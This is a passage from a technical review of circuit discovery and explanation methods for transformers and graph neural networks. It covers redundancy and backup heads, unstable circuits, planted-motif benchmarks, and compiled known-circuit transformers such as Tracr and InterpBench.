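where $\eta$ sets the strength. Suppose an important edge scores 0.70 and then 0.65, while an unimportant one scores 0.80 and then 0.40. With $\eta = 1$ the new scores are 0.665 and 0.48, which puts the important edge first. The method needs one extra pass and adds about 4–6% to the running time, and Tai and colleagues report better explanations across designs and datasets. A large $\eta$ can alter the graph so much that the GNN's prediction shifts.

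This kind of consistency is still weak evidence for an explanation. If an extractor selects only $a$ from an OR gate, a second pass will select $a$ again because $b$ is gone. Similarly, in Azzolin and colleagues' coloured graphs, an extractor that signals the label with a green node selects that node again when nothing else is left.

### Backup heads

The Backup Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit were an early sign of redundancy in transformers. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues observed that ablating a layer can trigger self-repair in later layers, and named this the Hydra effect.

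A backup head stays largely inactive until the primary head fails, so it isn't quite an OR gate. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare this to a standard example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without her throw, so a simple removal test suggests her throw had no effect. The usual solution is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so that the bottle survives when Suzy's throw is removed.

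The interaction defined above is −1 both for an OR gate and for a primary head with a perfect backup, so it doesn't distinguish these two kinds of redundancy. Removing the primary head while holding the backup at its normal value does. If the backup is normally inactive, this destroys the output, whereas the same test on an OR gate leaves the output unchanged because the other input is already at 1.

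Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply this to the IOI circuit by fixing heads that come after the patched ones at their values on the original prompt. Without this step, the backups as a group appeared more important than the Name Movers, with effects of 0.74 and 0.14. Averaging over different choices of which heads to fix reversed the order, with effects of 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the Name Movers.

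The search method JuntaLearner scores sets of heads instead of single heads. It gives each head a trainable number. At every step, it adds random noise to these numbers, patches the $k$ heads with the highest totals all at once, and measures how far the logit difference falls. It then adjusts the numbers to favour sets that cause larger drops. The size $k$ starts large so the search can find heads that matter only in combination, then shrinks so it can separate the useful heads in a set from the rest. The method can also hold some or all of the later heads fixed during each test.

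The comparison covers five tasks in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives each method's average circuit recognition score for kill, faithfulness and net.

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching each head separately | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
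| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

The first row favors JuntaLearner because it uses the settings that scored highest on each task and measure. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner barely outperforms exact patching of single heads, which ignores interactions. Most of its lead over EAP and EAP-IG may therefore come from their use of gradient approximations rather than from its handling of interactions.

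Fixing all later heads lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama, while on Qwen3 it raised the net score but lowered the other two. Starting with large sets of heads worked better on every model than training on single heads throughout. JuntaLearner's practical advantage is speed on large models. It took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest Llama task, while exact patching took 97. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was slower than exact patching. The main experiments cover only attention heads, so they can't show how MLP blocks compensate for one another.

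### Perfect circuits for XOR

In a large model, nobody knows how many good circuits a search has missed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using networks small enough to check completely. One network has two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons, and it computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They enumerated its subnetworks and found many that compute XOR perfectly without the rest of the network.

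Many of these circuits also had more than one possible interpretation. Méloux and colleagues looked for logic gates whose values match the activations of a circuit's neurons at every step, and found several valid assignments for the same circuit. Choosing where the computation happens therefore doesn't determine what the computation is.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR has several natural algorithms. One checks that at least one input is 1 but not both, while another looks for $a$ without $b$ or $b$ without $a$. To test an algorithm, a researcher picks neurons that might hold one of its intermediate values, replaces their activations with those from another input, and checks whether the output changes as it would if the network used that algorithm. They tried only two algorithms and found perfect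 implementations of both in the same network, each in several places. These explanations conflict because they attribute different intermediate steps to the same computation.

Ties are so common here because the network has far more subsets of connections than functions they could compute. Its 18 connections have $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ subsets, but two binary inputs allow only 16 possible functions, so an average of 16,384 subsets share each function. The figure for XOR is probably lower, because many subsets compute a constant, but four input combinations are still far too few to identify one circuit. The toy result shows that more than one explanation can agree perfectly with the model and pass a swapping test. It doesn't show how many circuits would do so in a language model, which can be tested on many more prompts.

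### Scores that change with the prompts

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025), another study from the same group, examines GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. It treats circuit discovery as an estimate from a sample. Each edge has an effect on each pair of clean and corrupted prompts, a search averages these effects over a dataset, and a selection rule turns the averages into a circuit. A different sample of prompts can therefore give a different circuit even if the model and method stay the same.

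To measure this, they drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with repetition, and reran circuit discovery on each. They also paraphrased prompts, varied the corruption, and changed settings such as whether to combine scores by mean or median. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

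Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every edge on every prompt for IOI in GPT-2 small and found that these effects differed widely between prompts. EAP and its variants, including EAP-IG, approximate these effects, which added more noise. Small changes to the data or settings produced very different circuits, and no method consistently produced more similar circuits than the others.

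Selection makes the problem worse because it turns a small difference in score into the presence or absence of an edge. Suppose an edge's effect varies across prompts with a standard deviation five times its mean. After averaging over 200 prompts, the standard error is still 35% of the mean, so sampling noise can easily move the edge across a cutoff. Redundant edges are probably especially vulnerable. EAP-IG gives the two inputs of an OR gate equal scores, so if only one fits in the circuit, sampling noise determines which one is kept.

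However, some variation between prompts reflects real differences in what the model does. For example, an edge may matter greatly for one sentence template and not at all for another. Measuring instability can't distinguish these differences from noise, which requires testing whether the different circuits do different things.

### When different circuits do the same thing

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* runs this test on a copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word and ten distracting words, then the first five words again, and must then predict the target. The rule is the same in all five conditions. Four conditions each use words from a different frequency band in the training data, and the fifth uses a control mixture. Running ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits.

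Circuits for different bands looked different, especially in the larger models. In the largest, almost all of this apparent specialisation was variation between runs. Circuits for different bands had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.37, and three separate runs on the same band, each with newly sampled words, overlapped by only 0.39.

The circuits were also nearly interchangeable. A circuit from one run was 99% to 102% as accurate on another run's prompts as on its own. The researchers tested the edges that appeared in only one band's circuits by adding them to the edges common to all conditions. These edges raised accuracy on other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on the band they came from, which kept an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. That advantage disappeared when zeros replaced the removed signals, but the larger models could barely do the task under that test.

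Swapping internal activations gave similar results. In the four larger models, when the residual stream at the last token of a prompt in one band was inserted into a prompt from another, the output followed the inserted activations at least 94% of the time. In these models, swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within one.

The study included a control to check that its tests could detect a real difference. It used small transformers trained to follow two rules. Depending on the first token, the model either copies from the prompt or answers from a memorised table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and table lookup on MLP blocks. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

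A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement also found circuits that differed between frequency bands but transferred broadly across them. But both tasks keep the required rule the same and vary only how common the words are, so there was little reason to expect a separate mechanism for rare words. The control used models trained from scratch to have two clearly separate routes. ACDC keeps or removes each edge for all token positions at once, so the study could have missed bands that use the same edge at different positions.

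### Two readings of competing circuits

These results may mean that "the circuit" for a behaviour is ill defined, because several subgraphs pass every test. Alternatively, the subgraphs may be variants of one mechanism, which a list of individual edges describes in too much detail.

The XOR network is the best evidence for the first reading. Its competing explanations include different algorithms as well as different edges, so a coarser description doesn't merge them unless it is reduced to "the network computes XOR". Some results from pretrained models also support this reading. Wu and colleagues found groups of templates for subject–verb agreement whose circuits shared almost no edges, and many of Rai and colleagues' circuits failed to transfer to other versions of a task. In those cases, "the circuit for this task" may refer to several mechanisms, or to one mechanism that needs extra parts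 on harder prompts.

The copying experiments favour the second reading, but transfer alone doesn't establish it. In an OR gate, $a$ and $b$ would each work on every prompt where both are 1, even if they came from separate mechanisms. Two other findings count against separate mechanisms. In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy, so the circuits shared most of what they needed. And removing a circuit reduced the model's accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to less than 0.5% in the rest. A complete second route outside the circuit should have kept the model working, unless the corrupted signals on the removed edges disrupted it.

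The redundancy therefore seems to lie in smaller pieces of a shared pathway. The edges common to all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. We would expect this if some steps can use any of several edges, because keeping only the edges that appear every time removes all the alternatives for such a step. The common edges also included many of the heads that earlier research had linked to copying. Previous-token heads record which word came before, and induction heads use this record to find the earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it.

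A coarser description of a circuit can still mislead. Many evaluations keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, including edges the search rejected. In the copying task, this raised the accuracy of the common edges by 22 to 85 percentage points, which made an incomplete circuit look nearly complete. Describing a circuit by its heads can also hide real differences. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Franco and colleagues found in 2026 that the same Name Mover Head can carry different internal signals for different IOI templates while playing the same general role.

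The two readings can both be right about different parts of a model. "Either $a$ or $b$ is enough" is a complete and well-defined explanation of an OR gate, although neither input is the explanation by itself. A circuit could likewise consist of the edges that every run selects, plus groups of alternatives for the steps that vary. *Many Circuits* recommends doing at least three runs and keeping the edges that most of them select. This gives a more stable circuit, but it may still keep one alternative and drop another without recording that they are interchangeable.

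Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation has to be unique. Any circuit that reliably predicts a model's behaviour may be enough for someone who only wants to predict it, but someone who wants to switch the behaviour off needs to know about the alternatives, because removing one input of an OR gate doesn't turn off the output while another input is active. Removing several competing circuits, first separately and then together, would directly test whether the model itself contains independent pathways. *Many Circuits* identifies this evidence as still missing.

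## Testing against a known answer

When several circuits match a model equally well, agreement with the model can't show which one is right. Researchers can instead test a method on a case where they already know the answer, and count how much of it the method finds. The graph field has done this since GNNExplainer, which planted five-node house shapes in a random graph. Tortorella (2025) still lists datasets with annotated explanations as the first step in the usual evaluation of explainers. But the planted houses only determine the labels. The GNN may have learned to predict those labels from something else, and an explainer should describe what the GNN uses.

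### Planted motifs and what a GNN looks for

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, preferred known answers to tests that remove parts of a graph, partly because such tests make redundant motifs look unimportant. But they also found that the standard planted datasets can mislead. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, summarises the pitfalls:

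- Bias terms: a GNN can answer "cycle" by default and "house" only when it finds a house. The cycle then plays no part in the prediction, so an explainer that fails to return it has made no mistake. *DT+GNN* (2022), which builds a GNN from decision trees that people can read, found exactly this rule on a dataset of houses and cycles.
- Redundant evidence: if part of a motif is enough to identify the class, the GNN may use only that part.
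- Trivially correct explanations: a method that ignores the GNN can still find the motif, for instance by picking the nodes nearest to the target. PageRank, which only looks at the graph, did best on the usual synthetic datasets in the comparison by Amara and colleagues.
- Weak models: if the GNN hasn't learned the task, a poor score may reflect the GNN and not the explainer.
- Mismatched architecture: some designs force the GNN to process nodes outside the motif, so a correct explanation has to include those nodes.

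Faber and colleagues built three benchmarks to avoid these pitfalls. None of the explainers they tested did well on all three.

High accuracy doesn't show that a GNN has learned the planted motif. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) examined a GNN that recognised motifs with 99.6% accuracy. The researchers generated graphs that the GNN assigned to a class called House-X, inferred a rule from them, and drew nine motifs that follow the rule. Only one is a real House-X, but the GNN was very likely to label all nine as House-X.

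### More than one right answer

The house has the same problem. In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) trained a three-layer GNN on the dataset from the GNNExplainer paper and gave it pieces of the house. For a node at the left shoulder, the GNN predicted the correct label from the square alone or the triangle alone nearly as reliably as from the full house, and with about the same certainty. An explainer that returns the square scores lower because it finds only four of the house's six edges, although the square may be all the GNN needs.

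Their remedy is to search for the right answer separately for each trained GNN. They would try several motifs around a node and choose the one that gives the GNN the most confidence in the correct label, preferring compact motifs. This ties the answer to the model but also introduces hindsight bias. In the star graphs of Schlichtkrull and colleagues, where the GNN counts black and blue edges, such a search could return a single black edge.

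Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found a second rule that fully solves the task in three of the four synthetic datasets they tested. In one of them, a GNN has to tell graphs with a house from graphs with a five-node cycle. A house has one more edge than the cycle, which raises the average number of edges per node from 2 to 2.08. A GNN can therefore classify every graph correctly by checking the average, without recognising either shape. For all three datasets, Fontanesi and colleagues treat nodes with more than three edges as the relevant ones under this rule.

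They trained three designs, all of which reached perfect accuracy, and scored explanations by the chance that a relevant node ranks above an irrelevant one. On houses and cycles, integrated gradients gave these results for two of the designs:

| GNN design | Score if the planted motif is the answer | Score if well-connected nodes are the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GIN | 1.000 | 0.412 |
| GESN | 0.776 | 1.000 |

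The same explainer looks perfect on one GNN and mediocre on the other until the answer it is tested against changes. GESN, whose message-passing weights are random and never trained, seems to have solved the task using the average. The evidence is less clear for some designs, because integrated gradients tends to favour well-connected nodes when the nodes have no useful features. On a dataset of grids, integrated gradients also gave GIN a higher score under the second answer, while another explainer gave GIN a lower one.

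A lenient score can hide these problems. For shoulder nodes, Himmelhuber and colleagues measured an edge AUROC of 0.98 for GNNExplainer. Edge AUROC is the chance that a method scores a random true edge above a random other edge, so guessing gives 0.5. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects the share of selected edges that are right, was only 0.51. Most edges near a house are irrelevant and easy to rank low, which raises the AUROC even if the top of the ranking is poor. GNNExplainer found 51% of the right edges when it kept six, the number in a house, and 82% when it kept 20.

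### GraphXAI

Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, responded to these pitfalls with GraphXAI, a library that includes ShapeGGen, a generator of test graphs. ShapeGGen builds many small subgraphs, each by adding nodes to a motif such as a house, and links them so that every node has between one and $K$ motifs in its immediate neighbourhood. A node's label is the number of these motifs minus one, and the correct explanation is the motifs. The generator also records which node features carry information about the label.

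For real molecules, which may have several valid explanations, they score an explainer against the closest one:

$$\mathrm{GEA} = \max_{M \in \zeta}\ \frac{|M \cap \hat M|}{|M \cup \hat M|}$$

where $\hat M$ is the explainer's answer and $\zeta$ the set of valid explanations. An explainer that finds only the NO₂ group then gets full marks, even if NH₂ would also do. But if the GNN uses both groups and the explainer returns both, the score falls to 0.5 for groups of equal size. The formula suits a GNN that relies on one of the alternatives, and penalises an accurate account of a GNN that combines them.

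On the generated graphs, SubgraphX was the most accurate explainer on average. All the explainers did worse on larger explanations. Their average unfaithfulness was 0.75 when the motif was a house and about 60% lower when it was a triangle.

ShapeGGen makes the answer unique in the data, but that doesn't guarantee it is unique in the GNN. With $K=2$, the GNN must distinguish nodes with one motif nearby from nodes with two. It could predict "one" by default and detect only signs of a second motif, which is the bias-term pitfall again. It could also learn a cue that happens to correlate with the number of motifs, as GESN did.

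### Circuits traced by hand

Known answers are scarcer outside graphs. In *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues note that researchers mostly judge explanations of image and text models by eye, because correct attributions are hard to obtain. Circuit researchers have often used circuits traced by hand as a substitute. Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC on how well it recovered circuits from earlier studies, and Bian and colleagues scored IBCircuit on how well it recovered the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small.

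Such a circuit is the result of an incomplete search. Zhang and colleagues found 63 additions to the IOI circuit that let it reproduce most of the model's mistakes. An algorithm that finds one of those heads is penalized because the head is missing from the reference circuit. The reference circuit is also ambiguous, since Wang and colleagues described edges but tested whole heads.

In transformers, backup heads and interchangeable edges are redundant evidence. If any of three edges can perform a step and the researcher who traced the circuit recorded only one, an algorithm that returns another looks wrong. An answer can also be trivially correct. A list of heads that the model needs for almost every task could overlap well with a traced circuit without containing anything specific to the behaviour.

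The bias-term pitfall depends on the type of ablation. Suppose a model closes every string with a double quotation mark unless one component detects a single quotation mark. This detector is the only component that distinguishes the two marks, and it outputs 0 on a prompt with a double mark. Zero ablation on that prompt changes nothing, so a search will discard the detector. A search with paired prompts will keep it, because patching in its output from a prompt with a single mark changes the answer.

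Weak models are easier to rule out, because researchers can check how often the model succeeds. But a circuit traced in one transformer can't serve as the known answer for another, because two transformers can solve IOI in different ways, just as GIN and GESN solve the house task differently.

### Transformers built around a circuit

A more reliable way to know the circuit is to write the algorithm first and build the model from it. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLP blocks can do. For example, a RASP program can compute in two steps what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". An MLP block can mark every "x" with 1 and every other token with 0, and an attention head can then average the marks over the text so far. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, turns such a program into transformer weights.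 Because the compiler assigns each step to a specific component, the circuit is known from the program.

Compiling a known program into a transformer's weights rules out an unknown second algorithm, because an untrained model can't have learned a shortcut. It also rules out a weak model, as long as the program is correct. But compiled weights look very different from trained ones, so a method could do well on them for reasons that don't apply to a language model.

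InterpBench, a benchmark by Gupta and colleagues from 2024, narrows this gap by training a new transformer to follow the compiled one. The training method, Strict Interchange Intervention Training (SIIT), assigns each step of the program to a component of the new transformer and works with pairs of inputs:

1. Run the program on one input, but replace an intermediate value with the one from the other input, and record the result.
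2. Make the same swap in the new transformer, at the component assigned to that step, and train the transformer to give the same result.
3. Swap the output of a component that has no assigned step, and train the transformer so that its answer doesn't change.

The last step, the "strict" part, discourages backup mechanisms outside the circuit, so if training has succeeded, a search can't find a valid alternative there. Tan and colleagues describe the resulting weights as closer to those of conventionally trained models.

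These transformers still resemble language models only to a limited extent. Each performs one small task, and SIIT removes the redundancy that makes circuits in pretrained models hard to identify. They also have no normalisation layers, so testing on them doesn't show whether a method still works when normalisation amplifies the signals that remain after an ablation, as it can in GPT-2. The circuit itself can still contain redundancy. If a program computes something in two ways and either is enough, the answer key contains both, but a search for the smallest sufficient circuit should return only one.

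The MIB benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, by contrast, uses pretrained language models whose circuits nobody knows. It uses CPR and CMD to score how well a method's circuits preserve the model's behaviour. Researchers can therefore compare methods on a model like Llama, but they can't use these scores to identify a circuit that produces the right behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't use.

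### A graph explainer applied to transformers

Tan and colleagues used known circuits to test whether tools from graph learning can find circuits in transformers. They first had to clean up the InterpBench benchmark, because 48 of its 86 model-task pairs have the same circuit as one of eight others. An average over all 86 pairs would therefore count a few circuits many times. They also set out to train new models from 30 RASP programs in a separate collection, and ended up with 8. One program took too long to compile, and 21 of the trained transformers failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, so they excluded these before scoring any method.

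Removing duplicates left 41 pairs, 16 for testing and 25 for training and choosing settings. No test pair's program or circuit matched one in the other group under any of five checks. The test models' graphs are small, with 110 to 1,520 edges, compared with about 32,000 in GPT-2 small. The median circuit contains 5.7% of its model's edges.

Tan and colleagues' version of PGExplainer keeps the original's main idea, a small network that scores edges and samples a mask from the scores. For each edge of the transformer, the network takes a fixed description of the linear map that the weights define between the two components. A removed edge carries its value from the corrupted prompt, and training rewards masks that preserve the clean output. Unlike the original, the network does not use final-layer vectors, which removes one source of hindsight bias. But Tan and colleagues train a new network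 for every pair, so their version cannot explain new cases without further training, as the original can.

Their other method, Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), does carry over to new cases. It trains a GNN on models with known circuits to predict which edges belong to the circuit, then applies the GNN to models outside the training set. The version they selected by cross-validation works on a line graph, in which every edge of the transformer becomes a node and two nodes are neighbours if one edge leads into the other. Each node starts with six vectors, including the edge's clean message $m$, its corrupted message $\tilde m$ and the gradient $g$ at the receiving component. These are enough to compute the EAP score, $g^\top(\tilde m - m)$, so GCL could in principle learn EAP's formula and improve on it. Message passing then allows an edge's score to depend on other edges, which is necessary when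 edges are redundant. Two edges into the same component aren't neighbours in the line graph, but they can exchange information in two steps through an edge that leaves that component.

The main comparison builds circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and computes edge AUROC from those ten points. EAP-IG had the highest median over the 16 test pairs, followed by PGExplainer (0.950) and GCL (0.946). ACDC and plain EAP were slightly lower. An explainer designed for molecules therefore works on transformers with fairly few changes.

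Other measures are less favourable. The table gives the median AUROC using every distinct score as a cutoff, the median precision and recall of circuits no larger than the true one, and the average CMD (lower is better).

| Method | AUROC, all cutoffs | Precision at true size | Recall at true size | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.054 |
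| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 | 0.168 |
| GCL | 0.945 | 0.534 | 0.462 | 0.179 |
| PGExplainer | 0.887 | 0.500 | 0.487 | 0.105 |
| GCL without message passing | 0.858 | 0.381 | 0.300 | 0.190 |
| Subnetwork Probing, gates on edges | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 | 0.047 |
| Subnetwork Probing, gates on nodes | 0.848 | 0.500 | 0.362 | 0.138 |

(In the first column, both GCL rows use a different GNN design, because the tuning procedure chose another one for that measure. ACDC and Subnetwork Probing have at most 16 cutoffs, one for each setting that Tan and colleagues tried.)

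ACDC leads on three of the four measures. PGExplainer drops from second place to fifth when the comparison includes all cutoffs, and only about half of the edges are correct in its circuits that are the same size as the true ones.

### Why the rankings differ

The calculation uses only ten circuit sizes, so it leaves most of the ranking unexamined. It tests no size between half of the edges and the full model, and joins those two points with a straight line. Suppose a method ranks nine of ten true edges in the top half and the last one at the bottom. The line rises as if the method found the tenth edge gradually, which adds about 0.025 to its AUROC. In a graph with 110 edges, the smallest circuits are empty, because 0.5% of 110 is less than one edge.

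The two evaluations also build circuits differently. For the ten sizes, Tan and colleagues used validation data to choose between taking the top-ranked edges and a greedy procedure that works backwards through the graph, so a good procedure can improve a method's result even if its raw scores rank the edges poorly. Either difference could contribute to PGExplainer's fall from 0.950 to 0.887, but the experiments don't separate them. Tan and colleagues treat the ten sizes as the primary evaluation because every method is tested at the same sizes. The comparison over all cutoffs is more informative about the scores themselves, although ACDC and Subnetwork Probing have far fewer points in it.

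AUROC and precision diverge because true edges are rare, as with GNNExplainer's houses. Suppose a graph has 262 edges, 15 of which belong to the circuit, and a method ranks 15 wrong edges first, then all 15 true ones. Its AUROC is $232/247 = 0.94$, but its top 15 edges, a circuit of the true size, include no correct ones, so its precision is zero. Precision at that size is more useful to someone who wants to read the circuit.

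Missing one essential edge barely affects AUROC but can destroy the output, so CMD, which measures behaviour, depends much more on particular edges. Subnetwork Probing trains its masks to preserve the output and does well on CMD when its gates are on edges, although many of the edges it keeps aren't in the known circuit. GCL learns from the known edges, not the output, and has the worst CMD of the complete methods. EAP-IG is near the top on all four measures, which makes it a safer choice than its ranking on any one of them suggests.

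The effect of message passing also depends on the measure. In the main evaluation, removing it lowers GCL's median AUROC only from 0.946 to 0.926, and retraining with another random seed typically shifts either figure by 0.014. Precision at the true size falls much further, from 0.534 to 0.381. Connections between edges therefore seem to matter most for choosing among the top candidates.

It is less clear that the transformer's actual wiring helps. Tan and colleagues also trained GNNs directly on the graph of components, and compared using the real connections with using no connections and with using all possible connections. With a design called DirGCN, the real connections gave the best median AUROC, 0.962 compared with 0.936 and 0.937. With DirGAT, the three results were nearly the same, and a transformer-based design did worse with the real connections than with none. They evaluated 46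 configurations, and the 25 pairs used to choose between them formed only seven unrelated groups. Among the GNNs trained directly on the graph, the one with the best validation score, 0.931, had a median of only 0.816 on the test pairs.

### Circuits in GNNs trained on known algorithms

*MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) brings circuit discovery from transformers to GNNs. It represents the functions that a GNN applies throughout its input as a computation graph whose nodes are single neurons. Each neuron is computed once for every input node, so MINAR averages each computation-graph edge's EAP or EAP-IG score over all the input nodes. The corrupted input keeps the original nodes and edges and changes only their features, which avoids the unfamiliar graph fragments that cause problems for graph explainers.

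MINAR builds a circuit by repeatedly taking the highest-scoring edge not yet included and adding the path through it from input to output with the largest total score. Every edge in the circuit is therefore on a path from input to output, whereas choosing only the top edges often leaves disconnected pieces.

The main test uses the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds the length of the shortest path from a source to every other node. At each step, a node $v$ updates its estimate from its neighbours:

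$$d_v \leftarrow \min_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} \{d_u + w_{uv}\}$$

where $w_{uv}$ is the length of the edge between $u$ and $v$. A GNN layer that takes the minimum of its messages has the same form, so it only has to learn the addition. In 2025, Nerem and colleagues proved that such a GNN must implement Bellman–Ford if training on a small, carefully chosen set of graphs succeeds with a penalty on large weights. They also worked out the smallest circuit that does so. Here the known answer comes from a proof about training, so it doesn't rest on an assumption about what the GNN learned.

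He and colleagues trained a two-layer GNN in this way and searched its 18,240 edges. EAP and EAP-IG both recovered the predicted circuit, which has only 10 parameters, but so did a baseline that ranks edges by weight size without running the model. Presumably the penalty on weights had pushed the unused ones towards zero, so the largest weights left were the circuit's. This is the pitfall of trivially correct explanations, and because of it the test can't show whether attribution scores add anything. The baseline would fail on a GNN that performs several tasks, because it gives every task the same circuit. Ranking by weight size would also be a useful control on InterpBench.

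MINAR also reports that, during training, the GNN seemed to compute shortest paths with a larger circuit at first, and to reduce that circuit to the minimal one long after the GNN could handle new graphs. In another GNN, trained on seven algorithms at once, MINAR found that related tasks shared parts of their circuits.

He and colleagues also trained a GNN on Bellman–Ford together with breadth-first search, which finds the nodes reachable from the source. Using MINAR, they found that the GNN had learned a shortcut for the search that used the distances it was already computing. Someone who had assumed a separate search circuit and used it as the answer key would have marked this correct finding as a failure.
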